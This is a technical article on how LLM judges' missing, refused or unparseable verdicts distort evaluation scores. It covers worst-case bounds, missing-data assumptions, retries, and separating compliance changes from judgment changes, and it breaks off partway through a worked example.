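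$$a + qv$$

The log gives $a = 0.42$ and $q = 0.20$, but it can't give $v$. Any rule that produces a single win rate has to assume a value for $v$, whether or not the researcher states it.

| Rule | Assumed share of missing pairs that X would win | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the missing pairs | 52.5%, as in all the rated pairs | 52.5% |
| Count each one as a loss for X | 0% | 42% |
| Count each one as a tie worth half a win | 50% | 52% |
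| Estimate each topic separately | 30%, as in the rated medical pairs | 48% |
| Report bounds | Anything from 0% to 100% | 42% to 62% |

X beats Y under two of these rules and loses under two others, with the same 80 verdicts.

The problem also arises when a model may decline factual questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions, 99% of them correctly, with one that answers 80%, 90% of them correctly. Overall accuracy counts a declined question as wrong, so it favours the second model by 72% to 4.95%. The hallucination rate, the share of all questions answered wrongly, counts a declined question as if it were right, so it favours the first by 0.05% to 8%. Accuracy on answered questions alone avoids counting declined questions as either right or wrong, but it hides how many each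 model declined.

### Why verdicts go missing

Whether a scoring rule is reasonable depends on why the verdicts are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases of missing data.

Verdicts are missing completely at random if every pair has the same chance of losing its verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran out of credit with a provider partway through one task, so Claude Opus 4.7 rated only 170 of 260 planned rows. If a script sends pairs in random order, a cutoff like this leaves a smaller but fair sample, and the unrated pairs can be dropped without biasing the results, but if it sends them topic by topic, the cutoff may remove whole topics.

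Verdicts are called "missing at random" if the chance of losing one depends only on things the researcher has recorded. If the judge in the example refuses half of all medical pairs, whichever answer it would have preferred, 48% is the right estimate. Dropping the missing pairs gives 52.5% because medicine makes up 40% of the questions but only a quarter of the rated pairs.

Verdicts are missing not at random if the chance of losing one depends on what it would have been, even among pairs that look alike in the records. Suppose X gives exact doses and Y advises seeing a doctor. The doses make X's answers more useful, but they also make the provider's filter more likely to block the pair. X would then have won most of the missing pairs. If it would have won 15 of the 20, its full win rate is 57%, higher than any of the single figures in the table.

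Difficult pairs can have the same effect. A judge is probably more likely to write an inconclusive essay, or to reach its length limit, when two answers are close. Suppose X wins 40 of 60 clear comparisons and would win 20 of 40 close ones, for an overall win rate of 60%. If the judge gives no verdict on any of the close pairs, dropping them raises X's win rate to 67%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues write that the verdicts missing from medical and other sensitive material are not missing at random. Their evidence is that judges refused the COVID-19 prompts at different rates. This shows that the losses depend on the judge and the material, but not that they depend on the hidden verdicts. If the missing verdicts in a log cluster by topic or length, they are not missing "completely at random". Telling "at random" from "not at random" would require the missing verdicts themselves. For sensitive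 or difficult pairs, "not at random" is still the safer assumption, because the details that trigger a refusal or make a comparison hard often also decide which answer is better.

### Worst-case bounds

Bounds avoid the assumption. Because $v$ is a share, it lies between 0 and 1, and so

$$a \leq a + qv \leq a + q$$

The lower limit is X's win rate if every missing pair is counted as a loss, and the upper limit is its win rate if every missing pair is counted as a win. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach in work such as *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). It is called partial identification because the data narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value.

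The range is always $q$ wide, no matter how many pairs the judge rates. If 20% of verdicts are missing, the range is 20 percentage points wide whether there are 100 pairs or 100,000. Sampling error adds further uncertainty.

A researcher can narrow the range by making an explicit assumption about the missing pairs. For example, if X would have won between 20% and 60% of them, its full win rate is between 46% and 54%. A reader who doubts the assumption can use the wider range.

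Comparing two conditions widens the range. If X's share of wins is $a_1$ in one condition and $a_2$ in the other, with shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ missing, the true difference lies between

$$a_1 - a_2 - q_2 \quad\text{and}\quad a_1 - a_2 + q_1$$

This range is $q_1 + q_2$ wide, so two conditions that each lack 10% of their verdicts leave 20 points of uncertainty.

Bounds can still be informative when the effect is large or few verdicts are missing. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether nine models became more willing to answer a small request after refusing a larger one. Two judge models labelled each final reply. As a check, Jordan treated replies on which the judges disagreed as missing and calculated worst-case bounds. Claude Opus 5's answer rate rose by 33.5 to 39.3 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 21.5 to 26.3 points.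 For Gemini 3 Flash, the judges disagreed on 20.2% to 28.5% of replies, and the bounds ran from a fall of 27.2 points to a rise of 18.0.

The bounds excluded zero for the other eight models, including GPT-5 mini, whose estimated rise of 5.2 points was not statistically significant. Both results can hold because the bounds account only for the missing verdicts, not for the chance that a different set of requests would have given another result.

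### Dropping a verdict or counting it as "No"

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* shows how much the choice between two common rules can matter. It tests DrugClaw, a system with two modes. The linear mode looks up the evidence once, while the graph mode links the evidence together and can search again. Two judge models compared each answer with a reference answer and replied "Yes" (1 point), "Partial" (0.5) or "No" (0).

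The main results exclude the judges' unparseable replies, which made up 47% to 50% of replies for graph mode and 30% to 35% for linear mode. An appendix reports an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts them as "No" instead. The term comes from clinical trials, where it means analyzing every patient in the group to which they were assigned. The scores below combine the judge's score, weighted at 40%, with measures of citation quality that don't need a judge.

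| System | Llama judge, dropped | Llama judge, counted as "No" | gpt-oss judge, dropped | gpt-oss judge, counted as "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, graph mode | 0.632 | 0.504 | 0.623 | 0.489 |
| DrugClaw, linear mode | 0.626 | 0.548 | 0.591 | 0.512 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.494 | 0.490 |

DrugClaw's graph mode leads when the researchers drop unparseable replies, and its linear mode leads when they count them as "No". One mode or the other ranks first under each rule with each judge, which the paper presents as evidence that its result is robust. GPT-5 also remains the strongest competitor. But counting unparseable replies as "No" shrinks DrugClaw's lead with the Llama judge from 11.9 points to 3.5, and graph mode falls slightly below GPT-5.

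The citation measures account for much of this stability. The Llama judge's score alone can be calculated from the weights, and on that score DrugClaw loses its clear lead when unparseable replies count as "No". Its linear mode falls from 0.656 to about 0.46, level with a competing system called DeepEvidence, and its graph mode falls from 0.685 to about 0.37, below GPT-5's 0.40.

Counting these replies as "No" is harsh, because a judge's unreadable reply isn't evidence that the answer was wrong. Worst-case bounds on the Llama judge's score run from about 0.36 to 0.83 for graph mode and from 0.46 to 0.76 for linear mode. These ranges overlap, so the verdicts alone can't show which mode gives better answers.

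### Counting a missing verdict as a tie

If a tie is worth half a win, counting missing verdicts as ties gives X a win rate of $a + q/2$, the midpoint of the bounds. This can look like a neutral compromise, but it pulls the result towards 50%. If X wins a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$ of the rated pairs, its new score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q)\,\delta$$

If 40% of a judge's verdicts were missing, its reported margin would therefore be only 60% of its margin on the pairs it rated. The difference between the chatbots would then appear smaller than it would with a judge that rated every pair and had that same margin on rated pairs.

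Real ties also need a scoring rule. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) studies people's votes between two models' answers, and discards ties because they don't favour either model. Other ways of encoding ties made the estimated margins smaller and increased the number of votes needed to detect them, but didn't change the paper's overall conclusions.

Lee found that ties from human voters were concentrated among models with small margins, so a high tie rate is some evidence that two models are close. A model's refusal to compare medical answers is not evidence of this. If a script records both as "tie", the researcher can't tell them apart without the original replies.

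Order swapping can also hide a refusal. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, an answer must win in both orders, so a script may record a tie if the judge prefers an answer in one order and refuses in the other. That tie looks the same as one caused by position bias, even though the judge never gave conflicting verdicts.

### Malformed replies and refusals in JudgeSense

When researchers measure whether a judge agrees with itself, they can drop a pair that lacks a verdict or count it as a disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues do both. If either reply is malformed, the pair stays in the score as a disagreement, but if either reply is a refusal, they remove the pair. (One sentence in their paper describes the score as covering only pairs with two verdicts, but the results fit the rule given here.)

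They argue that a malformed reply is complete and reflects a judgment that the parser couldn't read, whereas a refusal means the provider stopped the process before the judge reached one. Counting a refusal as a disagreement would imply that the judge had given two conflicting verdicts. Treating "refused" as its own verdict would be worse, because a judge that refused everything would get a perfect score for agreeing with itself.

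One objection to scoring malformed replies as disagreements is that they are missing judgments too. If a judge returns a bare "B" under one wording and a "B" inside code-block markers under the other, it has given the same verdict twice, but a strict parser will cause the pair to be scored as a disagreement. Some malformed replies contain no judgment at all, including written refusals that the provider didn't flag. The same refusal can therefore lower one judge's score and leave another's unchanged, depending on whether the provider flagged it.

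On the COVID-19 passages, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with itself on unchanged repeats of the same prompt 68.5% of the time for one of the two sets of wordings and 89.3% for the other. The malformed rates were 32.7% and 12.2%, and it seems almost certain that the set with more malformed replies had the lower agreement. With that pairing, both agreement figures are about what one would expect if every readable verdict had matched its repeat. The rule makes the judge look erratic, though its readable verdicts were probably very stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues recognise the problem and exclude this result from their conclusions about wording.

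Researchers still have a good reason to penalise malformed replies. If they dropped these replies, a judge that gave unreadable replies on hard pairs and consistent verdicts on easy ones would get an excellent score. A developer who needs a usable verdict every time should count both malformed replies and refusals as failures. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate an alternative score that treats every refusal as a disagreement.

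Refusals and malformed replies are both missing data for a researcher who wants to know whether the judgment changed, so the bounds should include both. The published bounds on Sonnet's agreement between wordings are 0.486 and 0.746. The gap of 0.26 corresponds to 130 unknown pairs out of 500, apparently those with at least one refusal. By a rough count from the published rates, adding the malformed replies would raise the unknown share to at least 48% and nearly double the gap.

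### Common support

A researcher can compare several judges or conditions on only their common support, the set of pairs that received a verdict in every one. Shaik and colleagues did this and kept 534 of 620 JudgeBench pairs. Every judge is then scored on the same pairs, so none can score better by skipping the hard ones.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used a version of this method to check their results for three Anthropic judges. These judges refused different shares of the COVID-19 items, so their original scores covered different sets of items. All three answered 187 of the 250 items under both wordings. Restricting the analysis to those items changed the estimated effect of rewording by no more than 0.008 for any judge, so the refused items don't explain the differences between the judges. "Answered" here seems to mean "not refused", because Sonnet's estimate would probably have changed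 much more if its malformed replies had also been excluded.

The result applies only to the pairs that remain. If five judges each independently miss 10% of pairs, only about 59% of the pairs have a verdict from all five. Sensitive pairs are likely to be dropped first, so a researcher comparing judges on medical questions may be left with the least medical ones.

Common support can also remove the effect under study. If a new prompt makes a judge refuse ten pairs that it used to rate, those pairs drop out of the comparison, although they show the clearest effect of the change. Statisticians call this selection on a post-treatment variable, because the treatment itself can alter which pairs are in the sample. The result is still a fair estimate for pairs that the judge rates either way, but a report also needs to give the number and topics of the excluded pairs.

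### Does a retry repeat the same task?

Retrying tries to fill the gap with a real verdict. Suppose that on each attempt a judge chooses A with probability $\alpha$, chooses B with probability $\beta$, and otherwise gives no verdict. If the attempts are independent and the script continues until it gets a verdict, the probability of ending with A is

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)^2\alpha + \dots = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

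Retrying until the judge picks A or B divides the probability of each by their sum, as constrained decoding does. A judge that chose A in 12% of its replies and B in 4% would end with A 75% of the time, after about six attempts on average. A log that keeps only the final verdict would not show that the judge usually gives none.

Without random sampling, the same request will usually produce the same reply, so the researcher has to change something before retrying. A higher length limit lets the judge finish comparing the same pair, but a new instruction or a shorter text may change the task.

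The judge first received up to 16,000 characters of the reply it had to label. If it returned nothing, Jordan's script tried again with 6,000 characters and then with 2,500. Jordan shortened the text because Google's safety filter can silently block a request and return an empty response. If all three attempts failed, Jordan recorded a blocked judgment with no verdict, and the main analysis counted the model's reply as not answering the request.

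In the main experiment, only 2 of 32,400 verdicts were still missing after this procedure. That number doesn't show how often a judge needed a shorter excerpt.

If a reply has fewer than 2,500 characters, all three attempts are identical and the task stays the same. Replies this short were probably common in the main experiment, where the final request asked for a single opinion. If a reply is longer, the judge labels only part of it. If the model writes 3,000 characters of caveats before giving its opinion, the shortest excerpt could make an answer look like a refusal.

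Shortening answers is riskier when the judge rates a pair. If answer A is correct for two pages and then recommends a dangerous dose, a judge that sees only the first page is rating a better answer than the one the chatbot gave. Only blocked pairs are shortened, so the problem affects sensitive subjects more than others. If two chatbots' answers trigger the filter at different rates, the judge would also read different amounts of their text.

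A researcher can measure the effect of shortening by taking pairs that the judge rated at full length and resubmitting each one both in full and shortened. If the verdict changes more often with the shortened text, verdicts on shortened pairs aren't interchangeable with verdicts on full ones. The comparison may understate the problem for blocked pairs, because the passages cut from them are probably the ones that triggered the filter.

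Retrying after a timeout needs less caution, because the script can send the same request again and the failure usually has nothing to do with which answer is better. When collecting the models' replies, Jordan retried temporary failures but treated blocks under a provider's content policy as final. Researchers can do the same with pair ratings, and save the number of attempts and any change to the request with each verdict.

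## How non-compliance appears as changed judgment

Researchers usually compare two runs of a judge by their average scores. Each average depends on both the verdicts the judge gave and how the script handled missing verdicts. If the judge rates fewer pairs in the second run, the average can change even though the judge would still choose the same answer in every pair. Researchers can calculate how much of the change came from the judge's verdicts and how much came from the handling of missing ones.

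### Splitting a change in score

Let $c$ be the compliance rate, $m$ the mean verdict among compliant replies, and $d$ the value that the script fills in for every other reply. For a choice between A and B, count A as 1 and B as 0, so that the mean is the share of pairs won by A. For a similarity rating, $m$ is the average rating. The score is then

$$S = cm + (1-c)d = d + c(m-d)$$

Write $\Delta$ for the second run minus the first, and a bar for the average of the two runs. The change in a product equals the average of each factor times the change in the other, and $d$ is the same in both runs, so

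$$\Delta S = \bar{c}\,\Delta m + (\bar{m}-d)\,\Delta c$$

The equation exactly splits the change in score into a verdict term, $\bar{c}\,\Delta m$, and a compliance term, $(\bar{m}-d)\,\Delta c$. The compliance term is zero if the judge complies equally often in both runs or if the fill-in value equals the average verdict. When compliance falls, a fill-in value below the average verdict lowers the score, and one above it raises the score.

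With forced reads, the average forced verdict can differ between runs. When it does, $\bar{d}$ replaces $d$, and the equation gains a third term, $(1-\bar{c})\,\Delta d$.

The verdict term can still mislead, because $m$ covers different pairs in each run. A judge that stops rating medical pairs will have a new average even if it rates the cooking pairs exactly as before. To separate this effect, let $k$ be the mean verdict on the common support, the pairs that the judge rated in both runs. Then

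$$\Delta m = \Delta k + \Delta(m-k)$$

Only $\Delta k$ is direct evidence of judgment drift, because it measures changed verdicts on the pairs rated in both runs. The remainder, $\Delta(m-k)$, measures changed selection, which is how far the pairs rated in only one run shift that run's average away from its average on the shared pairs.

### One judge and four possible results

Suppose a judge compares items A and B in 1,000 pairs, with A always first, and picks A in 600. Later it judges the pairs the same way but fails to rate 200 of them, including 180 in which it had picked A. It therefore returns 800 verdicts, 420 of them for A.

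| Method | Share for A in the second run | Apparent change from 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Count each failure as B | 0.42 | Down 18 points |
| Drop the failures | 0.525 | Down 7.5 points |
| Use a forced read that always takes the first item | 0.62 | Up 2 points |
| Compare only the 800 pairs rated both times | 0.525, as in the first run | None |

The same 800 verdicts can support a large shift towards B, a smaller one, or a slight shift towards A. None of them happened.

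The formula accounts for the 18-point fall. Compliance went from 1 to 0.8 and the mean verdict from 0.60 to 0.525, so the averages are 0.9 and 0.5625. With a fill-in value of 0,

$$\Delta S = 0.9(-0.075) + 0.5625(-0.2) = -0.0675 - 0.1125 = -0.18$$

On the common support, the judge picked A on 420 of 800 pairs both times, so $\Delta k$ is zero and the verdict term, 6.75 of the 18 points, comes entirely from selection. The judge had picked A on 90% of the pairs that it later failed to rate, so losing those pairs lowered the share of A picks among the pairs it still rated. Without the comparison on the common support, a researcher might attribute the 6.75 points to changed verdicts.

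For the forced read, the fill-in value is 1. The verdict term stays at −0.0675 and the compliance term becomes +0.0875, which gives the 2-point rise. Only a fill-in value of 0.9 would give the right answer, and a researcher with only the second run's log cannot know that.

The worst-case bounds for the second run are 0.42 and 0.62. This range includes the original 0.60, so the second run is compatible with no change. It is also compatible with an 18-point fall, because the log contains no evidence about the 200 missing pairs. The 800 pairs judged in both runs show only that the judge was stable on those pairs. In this example, we know the judgments on the missing pairs are unchanged only because we assumed it.

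If the script counts failures as B, 180 pairs appear to move from A to B and none moves back, so McNemar's test would give a p-value close to zero. The recorded scores did change, and not by chance, but the test can't distinguish a new preference from a missing verdict.

Much smaller losses of compliance can matter on a rating scale. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model and asks it to rate the similarity of concepts from 1 to 7, and the script records a 1 whenever it can't find a number. The readable ratings average 4.5 before and after fine-tuning, but compliance falls from 98% to 88%. The compliance term is then $3.5 \times (-0.10)$, so the recorded average similarity drops by 0.35. The researcher might conclude that fine-tuning had pushed the concepts apart, when the model had only started to add text that the script couldn't parse.

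### Two results for Claude Sonnet 4.5

*JudgeSense* contains two results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that look like findings about judgment. One is that the model seems to avoid answering A. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that follows the content should pick A about half the time. Across 50 combinations of judge and pair task, the share of A answers ranged from 4.5% to 60%, with medians close to 50%. Sonnet gave the 4.5% share on the preference task, which taken at face value would be an extreme bias towards the item shown second.

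Bellibatlu and colleagues attribute this result to parse failure instead. On this task, 43% of Sonnet's outputs were malformed, and the run covered only 44 of 260 planned rows. They kept the result in the published range because they did not want to exclude the one that reflected worst on their design.

Their parse-failure explanation accounts for the 4.5% share for A, however, only if nearly all the unreadable replies favoured A, assuming that both rates cover the same replies. If the parser had lost A and B answers equally often, a loss of 43% would have lowered the share for A from 50% to only about 28%. A strict parser might reject an opening "A" because it could be an article while accepting an opening "B", but that is only a guess. Counting the malformed replies as unknown puts Sonnet's true share for A anywhere between 4.5% and about 48%. The 4.5% is therefore poor evidence of position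 bias, but the rates don't rule it out.

Non-compliance can also look like sensitivity to wording. On the COVID-19 passages, Sonnet refused 24.7% of requests, and 22.4% of its remaining replies were malformed. Its agreement between two wordings was 15.8 percentage points lower than its agreement on exact repeats (95% interval 11.0 to 20.6). This was the largest drop of any judge on the task, and the other 24 averaged a drop of 3.4 points. A reader who saw only the estimate and its interval would conclude that Sonnet's judgments depended heavily on phrasing.

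The malformed replies could produce a loss of this size without any change in judgment. The parser failed on 32.7% of replies under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other, and the scoring rule counts a malformed reply as a disagreement. If every readable verdict matched, and an exact repeat failed whenever the original did, agreement on repeats would equal the average readable share, about 77.6%. Agreement between the wordings would equal the share of pairs with a readable verdict under both, which is between 55.1% and 67.3%, depending on how often both wordings fail on the same pair. Rewording would then appear to lower agreement by 10 to 22 points because of formatting alone, and the observed loss is within that range.

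For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't count the result as evidence about wording. They also point out that a script which merged refusals with malformed output would report a format failure rate of 41.7%. A developer who saw that number might rewrite the format instruction, which would probably do little to reduce refusals.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known case of this confusion began with a study of ordinary tasks, not pair ratings. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

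One test used 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a site that runs submitted code against its own tests. The prompt asked for the code only, and the researchers submitted each reply exactly as the model wrote it. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had started putting code-block markers around its programs, making the submissions invalid. The result changed when the researchers removed everything that wasn't code.

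| Version | Reply as written | Extra text removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

In June, GPT-4 wrote 35 correct programs out of 50 but delivered only five of them in a form that LeetCode accepted. Its performance appeared to collapse because the other 30 did not comply with the required format and were scored as zero. The rise from 26 correct programs to 35 suggests the code had improved, though with 50 problems some of the rise could be chance.

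Another test was closer to a rating task. The researchers gave each version 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and asked it to pick the best option. GPT-4's response rate dropped from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. When asked about the future importance of the United States in the world, the March version predicted a decline, while the June version replied that the question was subjective and that it had no personal opinions. The June version answered fewer than a quarter of the questions, so its data can't show whether GPT-4's opinions had changed on the rest.

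GPT-3.5, by contrast, answered nearly every question both times, and 27% of its answers changed. When the researchers ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Missing answers and randomness can't account for most of that 27%, so it is much better evidence of changed judgment than anything in GPT-4's results.

Formatting could also make a model appear to improve. On questions that required several facts from Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The software that ran the test expected replies in a fixed format. In the paper's example, the March version found the right answer, but the software could not parse its reply. Chen, Zaharia and Zou offer this as one explanation for the rise. They did not rescore the March replies with a more tolerant parser, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from formatting.

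In the most extreme case, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer. A parser that ignored capitalization would presumably have recorded almost no change.

### The critique and the revision

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that readers had confused capability with behaviour. A model has a capability if it can do a task under some prompt, whereas its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies regularly fine-tune their models, which can change behaviour a great deal without removing the capability. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study had not evaluated whether the code was correct, so the June version lost marks for responses intended to be more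 helpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in a test that asked whether a number was prime. The first version of the study used only prime numbers. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". This change in the default answer had looked like a loss of mathematical ability.

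Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised their study to include results with extra text removed and to test 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on this balanced set still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper misprints the total as 99.7%), which supports the critique. The March accuracy fits less well with a model that nearly always guesses "prime".

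The choice of composite numbers may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes, each greater than 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs at random from the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even. A model that called a number prime unless it found an obvious factor would do badly on the first set and fairly well on the second.

The two sides of the dispute over code were measuring different things, so it has no single answer. A developer whose program runs the reply directly has a real problem if the success rate falls to 10%, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou maintain, but the 70% is the relevant figure for a researcher who wants to know whether GPT-4 can still write code. The same distinction applies to a judge's missing verdicts.

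### What later work found

Not every test showed large swings, even in 2023. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 language benchmarks at monthly and daily intervals. According to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, most of the performance shifts *ChatLog* reported were below 5%.

Later studies have also found changes in deployed models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. It also describes a study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across successive versions of 14 models. The paper calls the 2.8% and 7.0% repeat rates from the ChatGPT study the closest published equivalent to its own test of what happens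 when nothing has changed. It criticises these studies, including the ChatGPT one, for not stating how small a change their measurements could detect.

Code-block markers around answers still cause formatting failures. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for answers in a data format that the prompt described but the software didn't enforce during generation. The markers were the most common failure, with 681 cases in 3,997 attempts.

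Removing the markers fixed only 48.0% of the replies. The rest also broke another rule that was missing from the original error message, usually a limit on field length. The ChatGPT study's remedy of stripping the extra text is therefore worth trying, but researchers need to check the result. With a pair rating, the text inside the markers might be a clear "B" or an essay with no conclusion.

Verma also tried prompts that discouraged the markers. Recorded length violations then became more common. The increase is consistent with the markers having concealed violations that were already there, so it doesn't show that the new prompts made the models write longer fields. Even a table of failure types can therefore suggest a change in behaviour when a prompt has only exposed existing behaviour. This test was exploratory and included only 60 runs.

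### Small edits to a prompt

Editing the prompt can also change compliance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that a prompt that looks more explicit can still make a model less likely to produce the required output, especially when the application needs a short answer in a fixed format.

Yuchen Zhu measured a much larger effect in *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*. Models from three providers wrote replies that had to contain three sections, and each provider's model then scored the other two providers' replies from 0 to 10. The format failures are in the replies being rated, not in the judge's own output, but the calculation is the same. The required structure was missing from 8 of 48 replies when the prompt stated it and from 34 of 48 when the prompt only implied it, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75.

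Zhu reports that the score fell and failures became more common on all five rubric criteria, and takes this as a sign of broad deterioration beyond the missing structure. The published averages also allow a narrower explanation. If every reply without the required structure scored zero, the 40 intact replies under the explicit prompt averaged 9.2, and the 14 under the implicit prompt averaged 9.4. The whole drop would then come from the larger number of replies without the required structure.

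The assumption that broken replies scored zero is uncertain. In one group, the judge found that all eight replies lacked the structure, and their mean score was 0. If the other broken replies scored above zero, the intact ones averaged less than the figures given here. Separate averages for broken and intact replies would show whether this is the case.

That same group of eight also shows how much can depend on the judge's prompt. Zhu had ChatGPT judge the same replies from Google's Gemini each time, changing only the instructions.

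| Version of the judge's prompt | Replies judged to lack the structure | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| First revision | 0 of 8 | 8 |
| Second revision | 0 of 8 | 10 |

The judge's decision about structure could explain much of the jump from 0 to 8, but not the later rise to 10, when the judge counted no reply as broken under either version. Eight replies are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate why Zhu advises against pooling scores from different versions of a judge's prompt.

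The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Some of Zhu's edited prompts preserved the required structure better than the original, so researchers can't assume that a small edit will leave compliance unchanged or that a simpler prompt will lower it.

Because the rated replies were identical, the differences in the table must have come from the judge. *Who Drifted* bases a monitoring method on this principle. The judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of human-labeled items. Since neither the items nor the labels change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels implies that the judge has changed. In the 1,000-pair example, this method would correctly attribute the differences to the judge rather than the items, but it would not show whether the judge was applying new standards or had stopped rating some of the pairs.

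### When filled-in verdicts hide a real change

Missing verdicts can also make a judge look stable when its judgments have changed. In the earlier example, a judge picked A on 600 of 1,000 pairs. Suppose that in the second run it again fails on 200 pairs, but picks A on only 400 of the 800 it rates. A forced read records the first item, A, for each of the 200 missing pairs, so the share for A is 0.60 in both runs.

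In the formula, the two terms cancel:

$$\Delta S = 0.9(-0.10) + (0.55-1)(-0.2) = -0.09 + 0.09 = 0$$

If the judge had picked A on 480 of those 800 pairs the first time, its share for A on the common support fell from 60% to 50%. The overall score does not show this drop. The two terms are unlikely to cancel exactly, but they partly cancel whenever they have opposite signs.

The problem remains even when the compliance rate is steady. If the script also fills in the same value every time, the compliance term is zero and the score moves by $c\,\Delta m$. A judge that rates 60% of pairs in each run and moves 20 points towards B on those pairs will appear to have moved only 12 points.

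Non-compliance can also inflate measures of agreement. Suppose a judge fails to give a verdict on the same 40 of 100 pairs before and after an update, and the script records A for each failure. On the other 60 pairs, the judge changes 15 verdicts. It has changed 25% of its real verdicts, but the recorded verdicts agree on 85 of 100 pairs because the 40 default verdicts always match.

Forced reads can have this effect because they tend to pick the first slot when a judge would have begun with other text. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* studies position bias rather than drift, but it contains a possible example. Qwen3-8B compared the same JudgeBench answers under two sets of labels, X and Y or 1 and 2. When it could generate text where needed, its flip rate was 51.1% with letters and 78.3% with numbers, a difference of 27 points. With forced reads, the rates were 73.1% and 90.5%, a difference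 of 17 points. Forced reads raised the lower rate more than the higher one, which hid over a third of the difference. The intervals for the two increases overlap, so the exact amount is uncertain.

A benchmark's design can also produce false stability. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct answer in slot A, and Bellibatlu and colleagues report that most judges scored a perfect 1.000 for agreement between wordings because of this layout. They withdrew that version and now show each pair in both orders. A judge that replied "A" to everything would still agree with itself perfectly, so they also check how often each judge uses each label.

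### Noise that looks like stability

Random verdicts can hide a change even when the judge complies every time. *JudgeSense* measures how far rewording a prompt lowers a judge's agreement compared with exact repeats. If the judge often contradicts itself on an identical prompt, its agreement is already low, so a new wording has less room to lower it. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 86.4%, and the effect of wording disappeared.

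The researchers later measured the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. They sent it the same items directly through Anthropic's service and through an agent harness, which is software that runs a model as part of a larger program. This harness sent the items in batches of fifty, and the researchers could not control the randomness of the output when using it.

| Task | Repeat agreement, direct | Repeat agreement, harness | Agreement lost to rewording, direct | Agreement lost to rewording, harness |
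|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 100% | 91.0% | 4.4 points | 1.0 point |
| Coherence | 99.8% | 68.4% | 20.6 points | 12.4 points |
| Relevance | 99.0% | 82.9% | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Preference | 96.5% | 88.1% | 8.1 points | 1.2 points |

In the last column, Haiku looks far less sensitive to wording inside the harness, although its verdicts were less repeatable on every task. A compliance check would have found nothing wrong, because every batch in the final data was complete and the parser read every answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues now decline to interpret any result with repeat agreement below 90%, which excludes 11 of their 98 results, including the one for Sonnet on the COVID-19 passages.

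## Separating changed compliance from changed judgment

When two sets of scores differ, the cause may be the parser, missing verdicts, chance or a real change in how the judge rates. Researchers can check these explanations one at a time with six steps:

1. Save every raw reply from both conditions, along with the prompt, the settings, the model version and the provider's reason for stopping.
2. Run the same parser over both sets of replies.
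3. Compare which pairs the judge rated in each condition.
4. Compare the verdicts on the common support, the pairs it rated both times.
5. Calculate worst-case bounds on the difference over all pairs.
6. Run the unchanged condition again and count how many verdicts change anyway.

The sixth step comes last in the analysis, but researchers need to collect its data early, because a provider may retire the old model version.

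### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has a model choose between X and Y on 400 pairs, fine-tunes it, and asks again. The script counts any reply it can't parse as a loss for X. X's win rate falls from 58% to 46%, which looks like a large change in preference.

In the saved replies, the fine-tuned model often puts its letter in bold. A parser that accepts bold letters finds 30 more verdicts in the new replies, 20 of them for X, and no more in the old ones. Counting these verdicts raises X's second win rate to 51%, so formatting accounted for 5 of the 12 points.

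The next step is to compare compliance.

| | Rated after | Not rated after |
|---|---|---|
| Rated before | 356 | 36 |
| Not rated before | 4 | 4 |

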